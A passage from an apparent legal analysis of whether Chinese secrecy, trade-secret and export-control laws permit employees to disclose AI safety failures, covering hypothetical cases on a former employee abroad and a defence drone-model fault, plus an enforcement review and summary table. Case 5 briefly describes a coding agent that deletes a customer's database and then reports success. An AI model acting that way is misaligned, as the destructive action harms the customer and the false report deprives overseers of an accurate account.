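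The answer would change further if the company consented, because it could then propose a joint test and use the automatic licensing that MOFCOM promises for joint research. MOFCOM also offers extra support for some exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an international body that China proposed in 2025. These exports must serve capacity building, technology sharing or joint rule-making. An institute in a member country might benefit, although MOFCOM does not mention safety tests.

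The employee could face prosecution, a claim for the company's losses and, if MOFCOM found a breach of the export rules, an exit ban. The ban is arguable under the current rules and would be easier to justify once the draft is in force.

### Hypothetical case 5: a former employee abroad who speaks from memory

A Chinese citizen who left a job at a Hangzhou developer two years ago now lives in Toronto. At a public workshop, the former employee recalls that a coding agent deleted a customer's database and then reported success. The former employee took no files from the company and names neither the customer nor the technical cause.

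The state secrets law clearly does not prevent the talk, because the incident was never classified and the speaker never held a classified post. If the speaker had worked on a defence project, the duty to protect its secrets would have no end date.

Trade secret law applies even when someone speaks from memory, because it protects the information and not just the file. The duty of confidentiality can also outlast the job. The outcome is arguable, because the company could say that the failure was confidential, while the speaker could answer that the customer already knew about it and that the bare fact has no commercial value.

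Only describing the deleted database clearly exports no controlled technology. Explaining in detail how the agent planned its actions might, because the Export Control Law covers Chinese citizens who give controlled technology to foreigners anywhere. The catalogue's rules apply less clearly, since they require a transfer out of China and the speaker moved abroad two years before the talk. Song and Guan advise companies to do export and confidentiality reviews before staff take long-term jobs overseas. If the former employer did so, its records may show what it told the speaker to keep private.

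Whether the talk could be a crime depends on who the customer is. An incident involving a shoe shop's database would hardly count as intelligence, but if the database controlled part of the electricity network, a prosecutor would have a plausible case even though the speaker shared no code.

The speaker's nationality affects which Chinese rules apply. Song and Guan explain that a Chinese citizen who has settled abroad automatically loses Chinese nationality on voluntarily becoming a citizen of another country. Keeping an old Chinese passport or household registration does not prevent this. If the speaker had become Canadian before the workshop, neither the Export Control Law's rule on transfers by Chinese citizens nor the new exit bans for citizens would still apply. But the speaker would still have the same duties to the former employer and would have to enter China as a foreigner.

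If a Canadian court later asked the speaker to testify, testimony given from memory in Toronto should fall outside the Data Security Law's limits on helping foreign courts. This is fairly clear unless the speaker asked a former colleague in Hangzhou to send the logs.

The authorities could not easily punish someone who stayed in Canada. If a Chinese citizen returned, the authorities could impose an exit ban under the new ground covering conduct abroad, but only if the talk had been unlawful and had endangered national security or interests. It is unknown whether they would look into the talk when the speaker next visited China.

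### Hypothetical case 6: a fault in a model for a defence customer

A contractor works on an image-recognition model for military drones. During tests in heavy rain, the model repeatedly mistakes ambulances for supply trucks. The contractor has clearance for the project and reports the fault to its technical manager through the approved secure system.

Some of this information is probably a state secret. The report could reveal the drone's classified specifications or the conditions in which it fails, and it must keep the classification of any secret material it repeats. But a person with clearance is clearly allowed to report the fault to someone whose duties include knowing about it. A defence customer also needs to know about such faults, because a commander might otherwise rely on the model.

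Whether the contractor can lawfully disclose the fault depends on the recipient's clearance. Describing it in an ordinary email to the CAC would be a leak, even though the CAC is a state body. The contractor also could not lawfully share the classified details with a colleague who works on the company's civilian chatbot, and sending the same report abroad could bring a charge of supplying state secrets.

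The contractor may be able to report the fault without revealing the secret. Article 19 of the 2024 secrets law allows organisations with the necessary capacity to mark which parts of a document are secret. Geopolitechs says this avoids treating a whole document as classified because of one sentence. If the marks covered only the drone's altitude and sensor settings, the contractor could reasonably ask the classifying body to approve an unclassified version of the report. Until that body answers, the contractor should not assume that the unmarked sentences are free to share.

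The answer could also change if the company sold the same basic model for traffic cameras and a civilian team found the fault independently, using its own rainy street scenes. The team's report would probably not be a state secret, because it would reveal nothing from the defence project. If the contractor had suggested the test after seeing the classified result, the report's status would be arguable, since the suggestion might reveal what the military had found.

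Export controls apply only if the information reaches a foreigner or leaves China. The Export Control Law then covers military products and their technical data. The draft catalogue's ban on exporting agents for defence systems may not apply, because a model that only labels images is arguably not an agent.

The contractor should face no penalty under secrecy law for reporting to the manager. If the manager ignored the report, the contractor could report to the customer's project office, provided its staff had clearance. It is unknown which outside body, if any, would have to investigate, because contracts and oversight arrangements for such projects are rarely public.

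### What export enforcement can and cannot show

Published export cases mostly concern goods. Mondaq's *《两用物项出口管制条例》实施一周年* analyses several individual cases and 201 customs cases that a legal database published between December 2024 and November 2025. The main items were rare earths, chemicals, graphite, critical minerals, metals, industrial equipment and drones. The most common violation was declaring the goods without submitting a licence. Nearly 70% of the fines were below 50,000 yuan, and almost a fifth of the cases ended without a penalty.

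These figures are a poor guide to case 4, because customs officers most often showed leniency when an exporter stopped a shipment or brought it back to China, and nobody can reliably recall a checkpoint once an institute has copied it. Some companies in the review broke the rules because they thought small or non-commercial shipments needed no licence, so a controlled item is not exempt just because an employee sends it without being paid.

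Much less is on record about technology. The Mondaq article on technology exports says that few compliance cases are public and that licensing decisions cannot be looked up. Neither source can show whether China has ever prosecuted or penalised an AI employee over a safety disclosure.

The lack of a published case would not prove that the authorities tolerate such disclosures. Chinese courts hear cases involving state secrets behind closed doors. A company can dismiss someone for breach of confidentiality without mentioning the safety finding, and police may reprimand a person without telling the press.

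An absence of known cases would not show whether the laws ban such disclosures. Few employees may have tried to disclose anything, and some may have reported to a regulator that dealt with the matter quietly. A known prosecution would also need careful reading. If an engineer had sent model weights and a warning in the same email, the court might have objected only to the transfer of the weights.

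The table sets out the six hypothetical cases as the rules stood in early December 2026.

| Hypothetical case | Deciding fact | Conclusion | Change that would alter the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer tells the CAC about a falsified assessment | The company owed the CAC an honest assessment | Clear: secrecy and export rules do not prevent the report. Unknown: whether the CAC would act | Sending a copy to a foreign newspaper |
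| 2. Employee posts anonymously about skipped tests | Whether the account is accurate | Clear: no state secret or controlled technology. Arguable: breach of confidentiality | Reporting to the CAC instead, or adding the test questions |
| 3. Tester gives a foreign journalist a dangerous result without technical detail | Whether the result bears on national security or interests | Clear: no controlled technology. Arguable: intelligence and trade secret offences | Earlier publication by the company, or adding laboratory steps |
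| 4. Employee sends a foreign institute a checkpoint and training code | The employee sends the technology without the owner's consent | Clear: serious trade secret risk. Arguable: export breach | The company's consent and any licence required, or sending only a description |
| 5. Former employee abroad describes an incident from memory | Whether the affected system matters to national security | Clear: no state secret or controlled technology in a bare account. Arguable: trade secret breach. Unknown: the response on a return to China | A customer that runs critical infrastructure, or a past classified post |
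| 6. Contractor reports a fault in a defence model | Whether the recipient has clearance and needs to know | Clear: the contractor may report to a cleared manager. Unknown: which outside body must act | Using an ordinary channel, or finding the fault independently in a civilian product |
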